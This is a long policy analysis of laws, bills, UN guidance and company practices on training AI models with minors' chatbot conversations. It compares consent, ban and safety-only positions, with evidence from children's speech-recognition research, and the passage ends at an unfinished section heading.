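California's main privacy law requires consent before a company sells the data of anyone under 16. Parents consent for children under 13, and teenagers aged 13 to 15 consent for themselves. As with COPPA, a company that uses the data to train its own model has not sold it. New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, goes further. It covers teenagers up to 17 if the company knows their age or aims the service mainly at minors. Without a teenager's informed consent, the company may process only the data it strictly needs for a list of purposes.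 These include internal business operations, but not research and development, so training a new model probably requires consent, even if the company does it in-house. The company must ask for consent separately and make refusal the most prominent option. But the teenager gives this consent, and a parent cannot veto it.

The clearest attempt to write position two into law was a 2025 California bill. According to *AB 1064*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, AI developers could not have knowingly trained on a child's personal information without consent "for that specific purpose". Parents would have given consent for children under 13, and teenagers aged 13 to 15 would have given their own. The rule covered training itself, so it would have closed COPPA's gap for companies that train their own models. The legislature amended the bill before passing it, and Governor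 Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its broad limits on chatbots might amount to a ban on minors using them.

Newsom did sign a later bill, Adam's Law, in September 2026. It applies to "companion chatbots", which will probably include some general-purpose chatbots, according to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026). From July 2027, a company may use what it learns from an under-18's chats only where necessary for purposes such as providing the service, keeping users safe and obeying the law. The bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), does not mention training or list parental consent among the grounds for further use. A company might argue that it trains to "maintain" its product. If a court rejected that argument, the company apparently could not train on the chats even with a parent's consent.

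More state laws may follow. By November, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. It marks Michigan's SB 760, which had passed one chamber, as restricting training, but that mark can mean either a ban or a consent rule.

### Bills in Congress

Both houses of Congress have voted for different versions of a bill to extend COPPA to teenagers. The Senate passed its version, COPPA 2.0, in March 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that it would apply the law's restrictions to ages 13 to 16 unless the teenagers themselves consent to the collection of their data. A 15-year-old could therefore consent without a parent, and consent to data collection is not specific consent to training.

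The House passed its version in June as part of a larger package, the KIDS Act. It would extend the definition of a "child" to include 13-year-olds and define a teenager as someone aged 14 to 17, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). It would also cover companies that "should have known" a user was a minor. Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) predicts that courts will ask what a reasonably diligent company would have learned. This standard could matter more for training than the change in ages, because a company that kept receiving sixth-grade worksheets from one account would find it harder to claim it didn't know the user was a minor. States could still pass stronger protections. In August the package was waiting for the Senate.

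Other proposals are broader. The CHATBOT Act would require a parent's verifiable consent before a minor could open a chatbot account, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026). But a parent could approve of the account and still object to training. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would allow legal action against companies that train AI on people's personal data without permission. Biometric Update's *Senators move to block unauthorized use of PII in AI models* calls the bill's definition of protected data unusually broad. The bill applies to people of all ages, so it would cover minors without giving parents a special role.

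The most detailed description of specific parental consent is in a bill that doesn't allow it for training. The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), which a committee advanced in August, would make chatbots stop using a minor's earlier messages after 12 hours of inactivity, or after three days in any case. A parent could extend these limits, up to 30 days overall. The company would first have to explain the risks, then ask for consent separately from its terms of service, with nothing selected in advance. It could not make the extension a condition of using the chatbot, and withdrawing consent would have to be as easy as giving it. A company could use almost the same procedure to ask for consent to training. But the bill would forbid companies to train on the data of users they know to be minors, even with a parent's consent, except for work on risks of harm.

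## Position three: never train on minors' conversations

Under the third position, a company may not train on a minor's conversations even if the minor and her parents agree. Supporters of a ban accept much of the case for separate consent, including the point that training carries different risks from using the chatbot, but they don't think a parent's permission can make those risks acceptable.

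### The argument for a ban

The argument has five premises:

1. Minors cannot judge the lasting consequences of contributing their conversations to a model.
2. The training mainly benefits other people, namely the company and its future users.
3. Once a company has trained on a conversation, it can't easily reverse the effect on the model.
4. Companies can get what they need elsewhere, for example from conversations that adults or other models write.
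5. Nobody, including a parent, may expose a minor to a lasting and avoidable risk that she can't judge, mainly for other people's benefit.

The conclusion is that companies should not train on minors' conversations, even with consent. The first four premises are empirical and the fifth is moral. Without the fifth, the others would show only that the training is risky and unnecessary, and a parent might still choose to allow it.

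The first premise fits a 9-year-old better than a 17-year-old. It also fits many adults, since hardly anyone can predict what a model trained on their words will do in five years. A supporter can answer that adults, unlike minors, are entitled to take risks they don't understand, but this is another moral claim.

The second premise is mostly right about any single conversation. The 12-year-old with the volcano worksheet may well use the next version of the chatbot, but her message will barely improve it. If every child's conversations went into training, though, she might benefit noticeably, and the "other people" who benefit would include other children. The third premise is well supported. Whether the fourth is true depends on how well the substitutes work.

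Medical ethicists had a similar dispute over the fifth premise half a century ago. The theologian Paul Ramsey argued in 1970 that parents may not enrol a child in research that isn't meant to help that child. US regulators later let parents agree if the risk is minimal, usually with the child's agreement as well. By the regulators' standard, the case for a ban depends on whether training exposes a minor to more than minimal risk.

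### What the UN and UNICEF texts support

The main child-rights text is *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights*, by the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child. It explains how governments should apply the Convention on the Rights of the Child to digital technology. The Convention is a treaty that generally covers everyone under 18. The Committee consulted 709 children in 28 countries, one of whom asked for "clarity about what really happens with my data".

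In its comment, published more than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, the Committee asked governments to prohibit companies from profiling or targeting children "of any age" for commercial purposes. It did not call for a ban on AI training. Profiling means inferring a particular person's traits, such as her health or mood. A company can train a general model without doing this, so the prohibition wouldn't cover most training.

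Other passages come closer, and support the second and third premises fairly well. The Committee wrote that organisations should use children's data only for the purposes they collected it for. It allowed for a possible exception where using the data in another setting could benefit "the child", which seems to mean the child who supplied it and not children in general. It also warned that intrusions on privacy can affect people later in life.

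But the Committee also accepted that a child, or a parent if the child is too young, can give valid consent to data processing. It asked governments to respect children's "evolving capacities", meaning their growing ability to decide for themselves. A single rule for everyone under 18 is hard to reconcile with that principle, so the comment supports specific consent at least as well as it supports a ban. The comment also isn't legally binding, and the United States, where most of the big chatbot companies are based, has never ratified the Convention.

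UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, published the third edition of its *Guidance on AI and children* (2025) with ten requirements for AI that affects children. According to CADE's *UNICEF updates guidance on AI and children amid rapid technological change*, these include strong data protection and privacy safeguards, which a company could provide without completely giving up training on minors' conversations. UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* says companies must never use children's data to increase engagement at the expense of their wellbeing. It also asks companies to let children say no without losing access, which suggests that companies may ask for their consent.

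Campaigners have been blunter about companies' motives. In a joint letter for the general comment's fifth anniversary, the 5Rights Foundation (2026), a children's digital rights charity, accused technology companies of designing products "to maximize profit at children's expense". The signatories added that the spread of AI makes this commercial exploitation worse. Their complaint supports the second premise, but the letter is about digital products in general, and someone could agree with all of it and still let parents decide whether their children's conversations are used for training.

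### Brazil's orders against Meta and X

Brazil's data protection authority has excluded minors' data from training, although its best-known case concerned social media posts, not chatbot conversations. On 2 July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training generative AI on personal data in Brazil. According to a law firm's summary, Campos Thomaz's *ANPD orders precautionary suspension of processing of personal data for Meta AI* (2024), the order suspended the part of Meta's new privacy policy that allowed such training. It applied to all Meta's products and protected both users and non-users.

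The authority cited a risk of "serious and irreparable damage or difficult-to-repair damage" to people's rights, as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Brazil Prevents Meta from Using People to Power Its AI* (2024). This concern is close to the third premise, but the authority applied it to adults too. Meta insisted its method complied with Brazilian law and called the decision "a step backwards for innovation", Fortune (2024) reported.

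Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* covers three stages of the case: the suspension, a decision to uphold it, and an action plan for Meta. At the end of August the authority let Meta resume training on adults' data if it informed people clearly and made objecting easier. Meta had to exclude data from under-18s' accounts until the authority reached a final decision. In effect, the authority applied the third position to minors, at least for the time being, and the first position, with better notice, to adults.

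An exclusion based on the account holder's age may not cover a photo of a 6-year-old on her mother's account. Human Rights Watch reported in June 2024 that developers were using Brazilian children's personal photos to build AI systems without the families' knowledge.

In December 2024 the authority made a similar decision about X, the social media company whose data helps to train Grok. It gave X five days to stop using under-18s' data for AI training, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*.

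Neither exclusion rests on a law that bans such training outright. Human Rights Watch (2024) explains that Brazilian law allows companies to process children's data only "in their best interest" and with a parent's "specific and distinguishable consent". A company that collected these consents might be able to train on the data, but it would also have to show that training was in the children's best interest. The best-interest condition is stricter than anything in COPPA, and it may be hard to meet if the second premise is right.

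### How California's training clauses changed

In California, legislators weakened two bills' limits on the use of minors' data before passing them. The consent rule in AB 1064, the 2025 bill described under position two, was already narrower than it sounded. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) analyses the May 2025 version, which restricted training only for "covered products". These included systems that score children's social behaviour or assess their emotions, and companion chatbots that might foreseeably offer a child therapy, create a harmful attachment or manipulate the child into harmful behaviour. The rule would probably not have covered a simple homework tool.

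Parts of the bill nevertheless came close to a ban. It counted everyone under 18 as a child, but its consent rule covered children only through age 15. Read literally, the bill let nobody consent to training on a 16-year-old's data. This was probably an oversight, since California's rule on selling data stops at the same age. The committee lists a second prohibition on training covered products with children's data, which has no exception for consent. It is hard to see how the two rules would have worked together.

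Industry associations objected that developers can't review every item in their training data, and that bulk collection from the web will almost certainly pick up something about a 16-year-old. This objection is reasonable for a rule about web pages but weaker for chatbot conversations, which usually come from accounts with a stated or estimated age.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, agreed in July to remove the consent rule. By 5 September the bill no longer contained any training restriction, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). Governor Newsom was therefore not rejecting a training restriction when he vetoed the bill in October.

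The next attempt began when Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). They abandoned it after child-safety advocates and other groups criticised it, and legislators built on its framework in the bill that became Adam's Law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes that bill as it stood in late June 2026. That version would have barred companies from using a minor's personal information for any purpose the bill didn't expressly authorise. Unless a parent allowed the chatbot to remember a minor's conversations, companies would by default also have had to delete them within 48 hours, which would have left very little time to train on them.

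The final law has no 48-hour rule, and a company could argue that it trains models to "maintain" its product. But in the text GovBuddy reproduces, the product must be one "requested by the child user", and a teenager who opens a chatbot has requested the current product, not its successor. Microsoft also leaves minors' data out of training, which makes it harder for other companies to call that data necessary. A court could well read the law as a ban on training general models on minors' data. Still, legislators could have settled the question by mentioning training, as AB 1064 once did.

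Two other provisions strengthen the data limits. A company that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the limits to everyone, so it can't avoid them by not checking ages. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Negligent misuse of conversations from 100,000 minors could cost a company up to $500 million. Families can't sue under this law over misuse of data, although they can sue over some other protections. Independent auditors will have to examine how large companies comply with the limits. The first audits are generally due by January 2029, and the public will see only summaries.

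### Other bans and exclusions

The Youth AI Privacy Act, the US Senate bill discussed under position two, is the clearest attempt to ban this training by law, though its exception for work on risks of harm brings it closer to position four. Other governments have relied on consent. Since July 2026, for example, China has required companion services to get separate consent before training on sensitive personal information in users' chats, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

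Some companies already exclude minors' data from training without a law that clearly requires it. Microsoft's policy for Copilot is closer to position three than Meta's exclusion of minors' public data in the EU, because it covers conversations and doesn't let a parent opt in. The policy shows that a large company can offer teenagers a chatbot without training on what they write, but not whether Copilot serves them worse as a result. Microsoft could also change the policy at any time, subject to local law.

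### Would models fit only adults?

Minors would still use chatbots under a ban on training with their conversations, and models tuned mostly on adults' conversations might misunderstand them. Such a model might, for example, be worse at telling whether "i cant eat" points to an eating disorder or to ordinary upset.

Child-rights organisations take this worry seriously. The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) and other bodies, says that most AI tools and their underlying models are not designed with children in mind. UNICEF notes that AI systems reflect their training data and that children from marginalised communities are consistently underrepresented. It says child-centred AI should deliberately include these children, but it also wants companies to collect as little data about children as possible.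 The Committee on the Rights of the Child warned of discrimination by automated systems that rely on "biased, partial or unfairly obtained data concerning a child". That warning could apply both to data that is partial because it leaves out minors' conversations and to data that includes them without proper permission.

Supporters of a ban reply that adults can build a system that is safe for children without training it on what children say to it. Teachers, paediatric nurses and child psychologists can write sample conversations, rate the model's replies and set rules for how it should respond to a distressed 12-year-old. Companies can also ask children directly, and a designer can learn a good deal from an afternoon with twenty teenagers without keeping transcripts of anyone's private chats. The Committee wanted companies to take children's views into account when they develop products,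 and it wanted governments' consultations with children to avoid "undue monitoring or data collection".

This reply is more convincing about how a chatbot should answer than about how well the chatbot will understand the question. A child psychologist probably knows better than any 12-year-old what a good response to "i cant eat" looks like. She may be much worse at inventing the message, with details like the missing apostrophe and the worksheet due tomorrow. The problem is probably worse in languages and communities where companies employ few specialists, which are also the ones UNICEF worries most about being underrepresented.

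A ban could still allow some ways of narrowing the gap. Evaluation doesn't change a model's weights, so under a ban limited to training, engineers could still test a finished model on real messages from minors and discover that it misreads them. They would then have to fix the problem with other data. The Committee also supports research "conducted with and by children" under strict ethical standards, so a company might recruit teenagers to write conversations for a study. The strictest version of position three would forbid training on those too, because they would still be minors' conversations. A milder version would forbid only the reuse of conversations that minors had for their own purposes. That version keeps the objection to harvesting, but it lets parents and teenagers consent to some training, which the fifth premise was supposed to rule out.

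## Position four: use the conversations for child safety alone

Under the fourth position, a company may use minors' conversations only to protect minors. It may train a safety classifier on them, test its chatbot on them and study them for signs of harm, but it may not train general models on them, use them for advertising or sell them. Like supporters of the third position, supporters of this one dislike building products out of children's private messages. But they think a company that learns nothing from a message like "i cant eat" may handle the same message badly when the next child sends it.

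Among laws already passed, Adam's Law in California probably comes closest to this position, because user safety is one of the few purposes for which it lets companies use minors' chats. A self-harm classifier clearly falls under that purpose. The law also forbids companies to sell what they gather from those chats, according to the text that GovBuddy reproduces. But it permits purposes other than safety too, and it allows some advertising based on a chat, such as showing an advert for running shoes to a teenager who has just asked about them.

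### Medicines that nobody had tested on children

The best argument for this position comes from paediatric medicine, where leaving children out of research harmed them. From 1962, US drug labels had to reflect what manufacturers had proved in trials and laboratory tests. Manufacturers had rarely run trials on children, so they added disclaimers to the labels, as *A New Ethical Challenge for Institutional Review Boards (IRBs)/Ethics Committees (ECs)* recounts. In 1968 Henry Shirkey called children "therapeutic orphans". *Paediatric Rheumatology Fails to Meet Current Benchmarks* reports that 81% of US medicines carried a disclaimer by 1991, and attributes this to the small market for children's medicines and ethical worries about recruiting children.

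Sick children needed treatment, so doctors prescribed the medicines anyway and estimated the dose from studies of adults. This often went wrong because a child's organs are still maturing, so the same drug can reach the bloodstream in different amounts than in an adult (Congressional Research Service, 2008). Some children received too much or too little, and some had side effects that adults don't get.

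Untested treatments could do great damage. In the 1940s, hospitals began giving premature babies more oxygen for longer periods without studying whether it was safe. Cases of retrolental fibroplasia, an eye disease that can cause blindness, suddenly rose, and doctors argued over whether prematurity itself was the cause. There was no definitive study until 1952, according to *Off-label psychopharmacologic prescribing for children*.

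US regulators first told manufacturers, in a 1994 rule, to check whether their existing data justified adding advice about children to drug labels, but *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations* reports that few good studies resulted. Congress then passed the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act of 2002, which built on a 1997 law. Under the act, a company that completes the paediatric studies the regulator asks for can get six more months of exclusive marketing. The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 also requires companies to assess certain new drugs in children, even if they don't seek the extra exclusivity.

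The results are good but incomplete. The FDA's *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act and Pediatric Research Equity Act*, a report to Congress by the US drug regulator, credits the two laws with adding new information about children to the labels of over 900 drugs. That information still arrives about six years after a drug's approval. A *Health Affairs* study of drugs approved from 2002 to 2018 found that 64% of new uses relevant to children had no paediatric prescribing information five years after approval, according to PharmaNewsIntelligence's *64% of New Drug Indications Lacked Pediatric Prescribing Info*.

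Chatbots pose a similar problem to those medicines. Most US teenagers already use chatbots, so a company that leaves teenagers' conversations out of its research doesn't keep teenagers away from the product. It has to guess how the product will affect teenagers from how it affects adults.

Adam's Law contains a rough equivalent of the 2003 drug law. From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to minors before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. Eichen and Leong list the harms it must consider, including severe psychological harm and intrusions on privacy. A company that tests only with public benchmarks must justify doing so, but the law doesn't specify whether companies should test on minors' real conversations.

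### The rules for research on children

Medical research on children is restricted. Under the research rules of HHS, the US health department, an ethics committee called an institutional review board must approve each study, and the conditions for approval depend on the risk and on who benefits.

| Type of study | Main condition | Parents' permission |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | No special condition about benefit | One parent can be enough |
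| More than minimal risk, with possible direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk and is at least as favourable as the alternatives | One parent can be enough |
| Slightly more than minimal risk, with no direct benefit | The study will probably yield vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition | Both parents, with some exceptions |
| Other studies of a serious problem affecting children | The health secretary approves the study after consulting experts and the public | Both parents, with some exceptions |

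"Minimal risk" means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or a routine examination, according to a summary by the University of Kentucky (2025). Researchers also generally need the child's own agreement to take part, called assent, if she is mature enough to give it. Under the rules, "mere failure to object" is not assent, so a training setting that is on by default would not meet this standard.

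Suppose a company wants to train an eating-disorder classifier on the 12-year-old's message about her brother and the volcano worksheet. She would get little direct benefit, because she needs help tonight and the classifier may not be ready for months. If the company removed the family's details and let only a few staff see the message, a board might judge the risk minimal. The company would then need one parent's permission and the girl's assent. If the board judged the risk slightly more than minimal, the company could use her message only if she had an eating problem, and would usually need both parents to agree.

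Asking a parent for permission would endanger some minors. A boy who tells a chatbot that his father hits him has written the kind of message a safety team wants to study, and the company can't sensibly ask the father. The HHS rules let a board waive parental permission in such cases if researchers put another suitable protection in place, and they give neglected and abused children as an example. This is an advantage over position two, which would never let the company use the boy's message. The waiver doesn't justify skipping consent for everyone, because a board has to approve it for a particular study.

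### Where the analogy fails

A drug trial tests a finished product, so its closest equivalent is evaluating a chatbot. Training a classifier goes further, because the company uses children's messages to build part of its product. The medical precedent therefore supports testing chatbots on minors' conversations more strongly than training on them.

It also matters whether a company needs the conversations. Researchers can learn how a 6-year-old's body absorbs a drug only by studying 6-year-olds, but a chatbot company may be able to use messages written by adults instead.

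The HHS rules cover only research that the department conducts or funds, so a chatbot company that trains a classifier with its own money usually doesn't need approval from an ethics board or anyone else. Drug companies want profits too, but a review board can refuse to let their trials begin, and the FDA examines the results. Someone would have to create similar checks for chatbot companies.

Another objection is that the benefits may go to other children. This is also common in medical research, where the rules keep the risk low when a child has nothing to gain. So the objection limits how much risk a company may impose, but it doesn't rule out the position. However, any doctor can read a drug label, while a company can keep its classifier and findings to itself. The girl's message would then help only children who use that company's chatbot.

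Finally, families in a drug trial know that they have joined one. The girl thought she was getting help with a worksheet.

### How a safety-only scheme could work

A company could answer several of these objections by building the medical safeguards into its own procedures. With the 12-year-old's message, a workable scheme might run like this:

1. The company moves conversations from accounts it believes belong to minors into a separate store. Its advertising, product and general training teams can't open it. Software removes names, including Callum's where it can find them.
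2. A safety team writes down a specific purpose, such as "detect signs of eating disorders in messages from under-18s and show them where to get help". It also lists which systems will receive the classifier's labels and what each system may do with them. "Improving safety" would be too vague.
3. An independent board reviews the plan. Its members might include a child psychologist and a privacy specialist, and none would work for the company. The board asks whether adults' or synthetic data would do instead, how risky the project is, and how the company will obtain permission and assent. It can refuse.
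4. The team trains and tests the classifier, then deletes the conversations by a fixed date, perhaps after 90 days. It might train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one child's messages can affect the result.
5. The company connects the classifier only to the systems the board approved. If it later wants to use the labels for something else, it has to go back to the board.
6. An outside auditor compares the approved plan with what happened. The auditor checks who opened the store, whether the team deleted the conversations on time, and where the classifier's labels went.
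7. The company publishes the results, including how often the classifier misses distress or wrongly reports it at different ages and in different languages. Other companies can then learn from its failures.

Keeping conversations only briefly can conflict with a company's other duties. In some cases, such as when a company learns that a minor has seriously harmed herself because of her conversations with its chatbot, Adam's Law will require it to keep the relevant records for at least three years. Families and investigators may need them. The company should keep these records in a separate locked store and not use them for training.

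The scheme would be slow and fairly expensive. A large company could afford it, while a small one might have to buy a classifier or join a shared project.

### What Clio can reveal about minors

A company can also learn from conversations without training on them or having staff read them. Anthropic built a system for this called Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how it works. A language model first answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups conversations with similar lists into clusters. It discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations. A model then writes a short title and description for each remaining cluster, and a final check removes clusters that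 still contain private information.

An analyst sees the descriptions and some statistics, but no transcripts. If enough other people had written something similar, the girl's message might be grouped with theirs in a cluster called "help with school projects while describing family conflict".

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they already knew. It recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also audited its output for 5,000 real conversations and found no clusters containing private information.

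Anthropic doesn't admit users under 18, so its published results reveal little about minors. A company that does admit teenagers could run a system like Clio on their accounts, and might find it most useful for catching its classifiers' mistakes. Anthropic's researchers used Clio to compare the classifiers' decisions with a separate model's ratings of how worrying each conversation was. The classifiers often flagged harmless statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons and often missed translations of sexual content. By making the same comparison with teenagers' chats, a company might find that its self-harm classifier misses a new slang term. Adults could then write examples using the term, and the company could train on those instead of the teenagers' own messages.

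Clio has limits that matter a good deal for minors. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the model may misread slang and sarcasm. The system also overlooks rare behaviour and can't prove that something isn't happening. If a 12-year-old has an unusual problem, there may be too few similar conversations to reach the minimum cluster size. Clusters also wouldn't show whether a child who had stopped eating had started again.

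Estimating age or distress this way is also risky. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model required to answer a question about every conversation will produce answers the text doesn't support. In its example, the model labels a user as disliking running because the user asked for book recommendations. "How old is this user?" could produce equally bad guesses unless "can't tell" is an allowed answer.

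Clio could still make independent research easier. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each studied roughly 250,000 conversations without seeing any raw text. They were free to publish findings that Anthropic might not like. Before the release, specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the clusters and failed. However, in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of synthetic medical chats. A company that studied distressed teenagers this way would therefore need to restrict who sees the summaries.

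### How far "safety" can stretch

The hardest objection to position four is that almost anything can count as safety. OpenAI already argues that training on users' conversations makes its models safer. If that argument were enough, a company could train its general models on minors' conversations and call it safety work, and position four would no longer differ from position one.

Safety work can also involve weaker privacy protection than ordinary research. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. This is sensible, since Anthropic can't ban a network of spammers without identifying their accounts, and a company that wants to help a suicidal 14-year-old needs to know which account is hers.

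But a company that can find distressed teenagers can also use that information for purposes other than safety. It could rank its users by vulnerability by averaging a distress classifier's scores for each account. The safety team could use the ranking to decide whom to help first, but a product team could use the same ranking to find lonely teenagers who might respond to more notifications. A future buyer of the company might also be interested in the scores.

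Supporters can reply that purpose limitation, the principle behind asking parents separately about training, forbids this. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) explains that under the GDPR, a company must name "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" from the start. The principle has exceptions, including consent and scientific research, and a company might try to describe ordinary product development as research.

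When conversations are used to train AI, the stated purpose has to limit the use of the finished model as well as the conversations. Otherwise a company could train a distress classifier, delete every conversation on schedule and then use the classifier to decide when to send notifications. Adam's Law would block one such misuse by forbidding companies to use personal information from minors' chats to target advertising at them. It is less clear whether the law would stop a company from using distress scores to make its own chatbot harder to leave.

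Purpose limits are also hard to enforce with technology. *Catch-Only-One* (2025) points out that anyone who holds released data can easily feed it into a model it wasn't meant for. The paper proposes a way to recode data so that only one authorised model can use it properly, but the tests used image models, not classifiers trained on chats. For now, people have to check whether a company keeps its promise to limit how it uses the data.

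Outside auditors could do much of this work. Under Adam's Law, large companies must repeat their audits every two years and give auditors the documents they reasonably need, but the companies may forbid auditors to copy documents or take notes. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which could leave out small companion apps with many lonely teenage users.

In a coalition letter about the bill, California's chamber of commerce objected to "the current insufficiency of the market for AI audits" and raised concerns about sensitive business information (CalChamber, 2026). The companies facing audits have an interest in saying there are too few auditors, but the shortage may well be real, and an inexperienced auditor could approve a scheme without noticing that distress scores were reaching the wrong team. That would be a reason to train more auditors and audit the largest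 companies first.

An auditor can use records to check whether distress scores reached the advertising system, but may not be able to tell from them whether a "loneliness detector" was meant to help teenagers or to keep them chatting. The independent board would have to decide that before training began. Without such a board, a complete ban would be easier to enforce, because an auditor would only have to check whether minors' conversations had entered a training set, not why.

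## Whether children's own conversations make models safer for them

Companies that train on minors' conversations and supporters of a safety-only exception both assume that this training makes AI systems safer for minors. If they are wrong, families who allow the training take a risk for very little in return.

"Safer" can mean that a system understands what a child said, recognises when the child is in danger, or gives a reply suited to the child's age. A system could understand the 12-year-old's message about her brother but miss the significance of "i cant eat", or notice it and still reply with diet tips. There is good evidence that children's data helps systems understand children, at least when the children speak aloud, but much weaker evidence that it helps systems recognise danger or reply well.

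### Children's speech

Voice assistants and talking toys usually turn speech into text first, so a transcription error can affect every later step. If a boy says "I took all the pills" and the software writes "I took all the pens", the text contains no sign of a possible overdose for a safety classifier to detect.

Researchers measure these mistakes with the word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with one made by a person, count the words the software got wrong, left out or added, and divide by the number of words in the person's transcript. A rate of 20% means two errors for every ten words the child said. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds many words.

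*KIRA* (2026) describes a system for screening children's reading. The system's developers tested seven existing speech models on My Science Tutor (MyST), a collection of recordings of pupils aged 8 to 11 talking to a virtual science tutor. They then fine-tuned (further trained) three of the models on other MyST recordings. The table shows the word error rates for those three and for Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech model.

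| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet-TDT-1.1B | 13.88% | 8.84% | 36% |
| Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v2 | 14.91% | 8.95% | 40% |
| Parakeet-CTC-1.1B (lighter fine-tuning) | 17.77% | 13.01% | 27% |
| Whisper-Large-v3 | 38.12% | Not fine-tuned | Not applicable |

The best model's error rate fell from about one word in seven to one in eleven. *K-Function* (2025) reports a similar benefit for phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words. Its models trained on 61.5 hours of MyST did clearly better than the versions without that training, and the best set-up had a phoneme error rate of 1.39%. The children in that test spoke fairly fluently, so a toy would probably do worse with a child who is crying.

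Existing models can do much worse in other languages. *Arabic Little STT* (2025) tested eight versions of Whisper on Arabic-speaking children and found word error rates from 66% for the best version to 415% for the smallest. The researchers conclude that models trained mainly on adults struggle with children's speech in any language. But dialect and background noise might explain some of the errors, and testing existing models can't show how much training on children's recordings would help.

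The English results don't fully isolate the effect of children's voices either. *KIRA* trained and tested its models on children talking to the same tutor about the same school subjects, so some of the improvement may have come from learning science vocabulary, which a model could also learn from adults. A fairer test would fine-tune a second copy of each model on adults talking to the same tutor. Children's recordings would probably still help more, because children have shorter vocal tracts and higher voices, and adults can't imitate them well.

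The choice of model also mattered more than the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the best Parakeet model made 24 fewer errors per 100 words than Whisper, and fine-tuning removed another 5. A toy company with a poor speech recogniser might therefore help children most by switching to a better one.

It is unclear whether more recordings would help further. Doubling the size of the fine-tuned Parakeet model lowered its error rate by only 0.11 percentage points, which the *KIRA* developers took as a sign that the data was now limiting accuracy. But the problem could be the quality of the data rather than the amount. *Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children* (2025) found transcription errors and poor audio in MyST. Where the human transcript is wrong, a model's correct transcription would be counted as an error.

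Researchers remove bad recordings before testing, which can make the results look better than they should. One filter in the *Adapting Whisper* study dropped every recording in which an older version of Whisper got more than half the words wrong. The filter catches bad transcripts, but it probably also removes recordings of some of the children whose speech the software transcribes least accurately. *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (2026) left out recordings of fewer than three words, because they give too little context to tell apart words that sound alike. That rule is sensible for a science lesson, but it would also exclude a recording of a child saying only "help me".

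### Recordings from research studies

The MyST results don't show that companies need recordings from their customers. MyST contains about 470 hours of speech from 1,371 pupils, less than half of it transcribed. The pupils were taking part in research on a tutoring program. Such research normally needs an ethics board's approval, a parent's permission and the child's own assent. MyST's owners license it to companies and let researchers use it free for non-commercial work.

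Brian MacWhinney and Catherine Snow founded an older collection, the Child Language Data Exchange System (CHILDES), in 1984 so that researchers who study how children learn to talk could share their transcripts. These researchers normally get families' consent for their own studies and then deposit the transcripts. They can replace names or restrict access to sensitive material. Much of the collection is toddlers and preschoolers talking with their parents at home.

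The best evidence for training on children's data comes from a research collection with about as many children as a large school. That evidence supports asking families for permission more than it supports training by default. It also weakens the argument that a company must keep its customers' recordings to understand children, which Amazon gave as a reason for keeping children's Alexa recordings.

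However, a company couldn't learn much about distress from these collections. MyST records children in science lessons, and few parents would let a researcher record their child during a crisis. Even hundreds of hours of speech recorded with consent might not include a frightened 9-year-old whispering.

### Recognising danger in what children write

The case for real data is less clear for text than for speech, because an adult who can't produce an 8-year-old's voice can still type "i cant eat". However, she may not know how often teenagers write such things when nothing is seriously wrong.

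Ordinary upset is far more common than danger, so even a classifier with a low false alarm rate can flag more false alarms than real cases. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 messages about food come from teenagers with an eating disorder. A classifier catches 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50 messages. Only about 15% of the messages it flags are real cases. If better training cut the false alarm rate to 2% and the classifier still caught 9 cases, it would wrongly flag about 20 messages, and about 31% of the flagged messages would be real cases.

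These numbers are invented, but they suggest that real conversations might help most by showing a classifier what harmless messages look like. A specialist can write a convincing cry for help but might not think of the many ways a 14-year-old says she is starving before lunch. Harmless messages are also less sensitive, so more families might be willing to share them. The company would still need some real examples of danger to check that the classifier still caught them.

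### Benchmarks for replies to children

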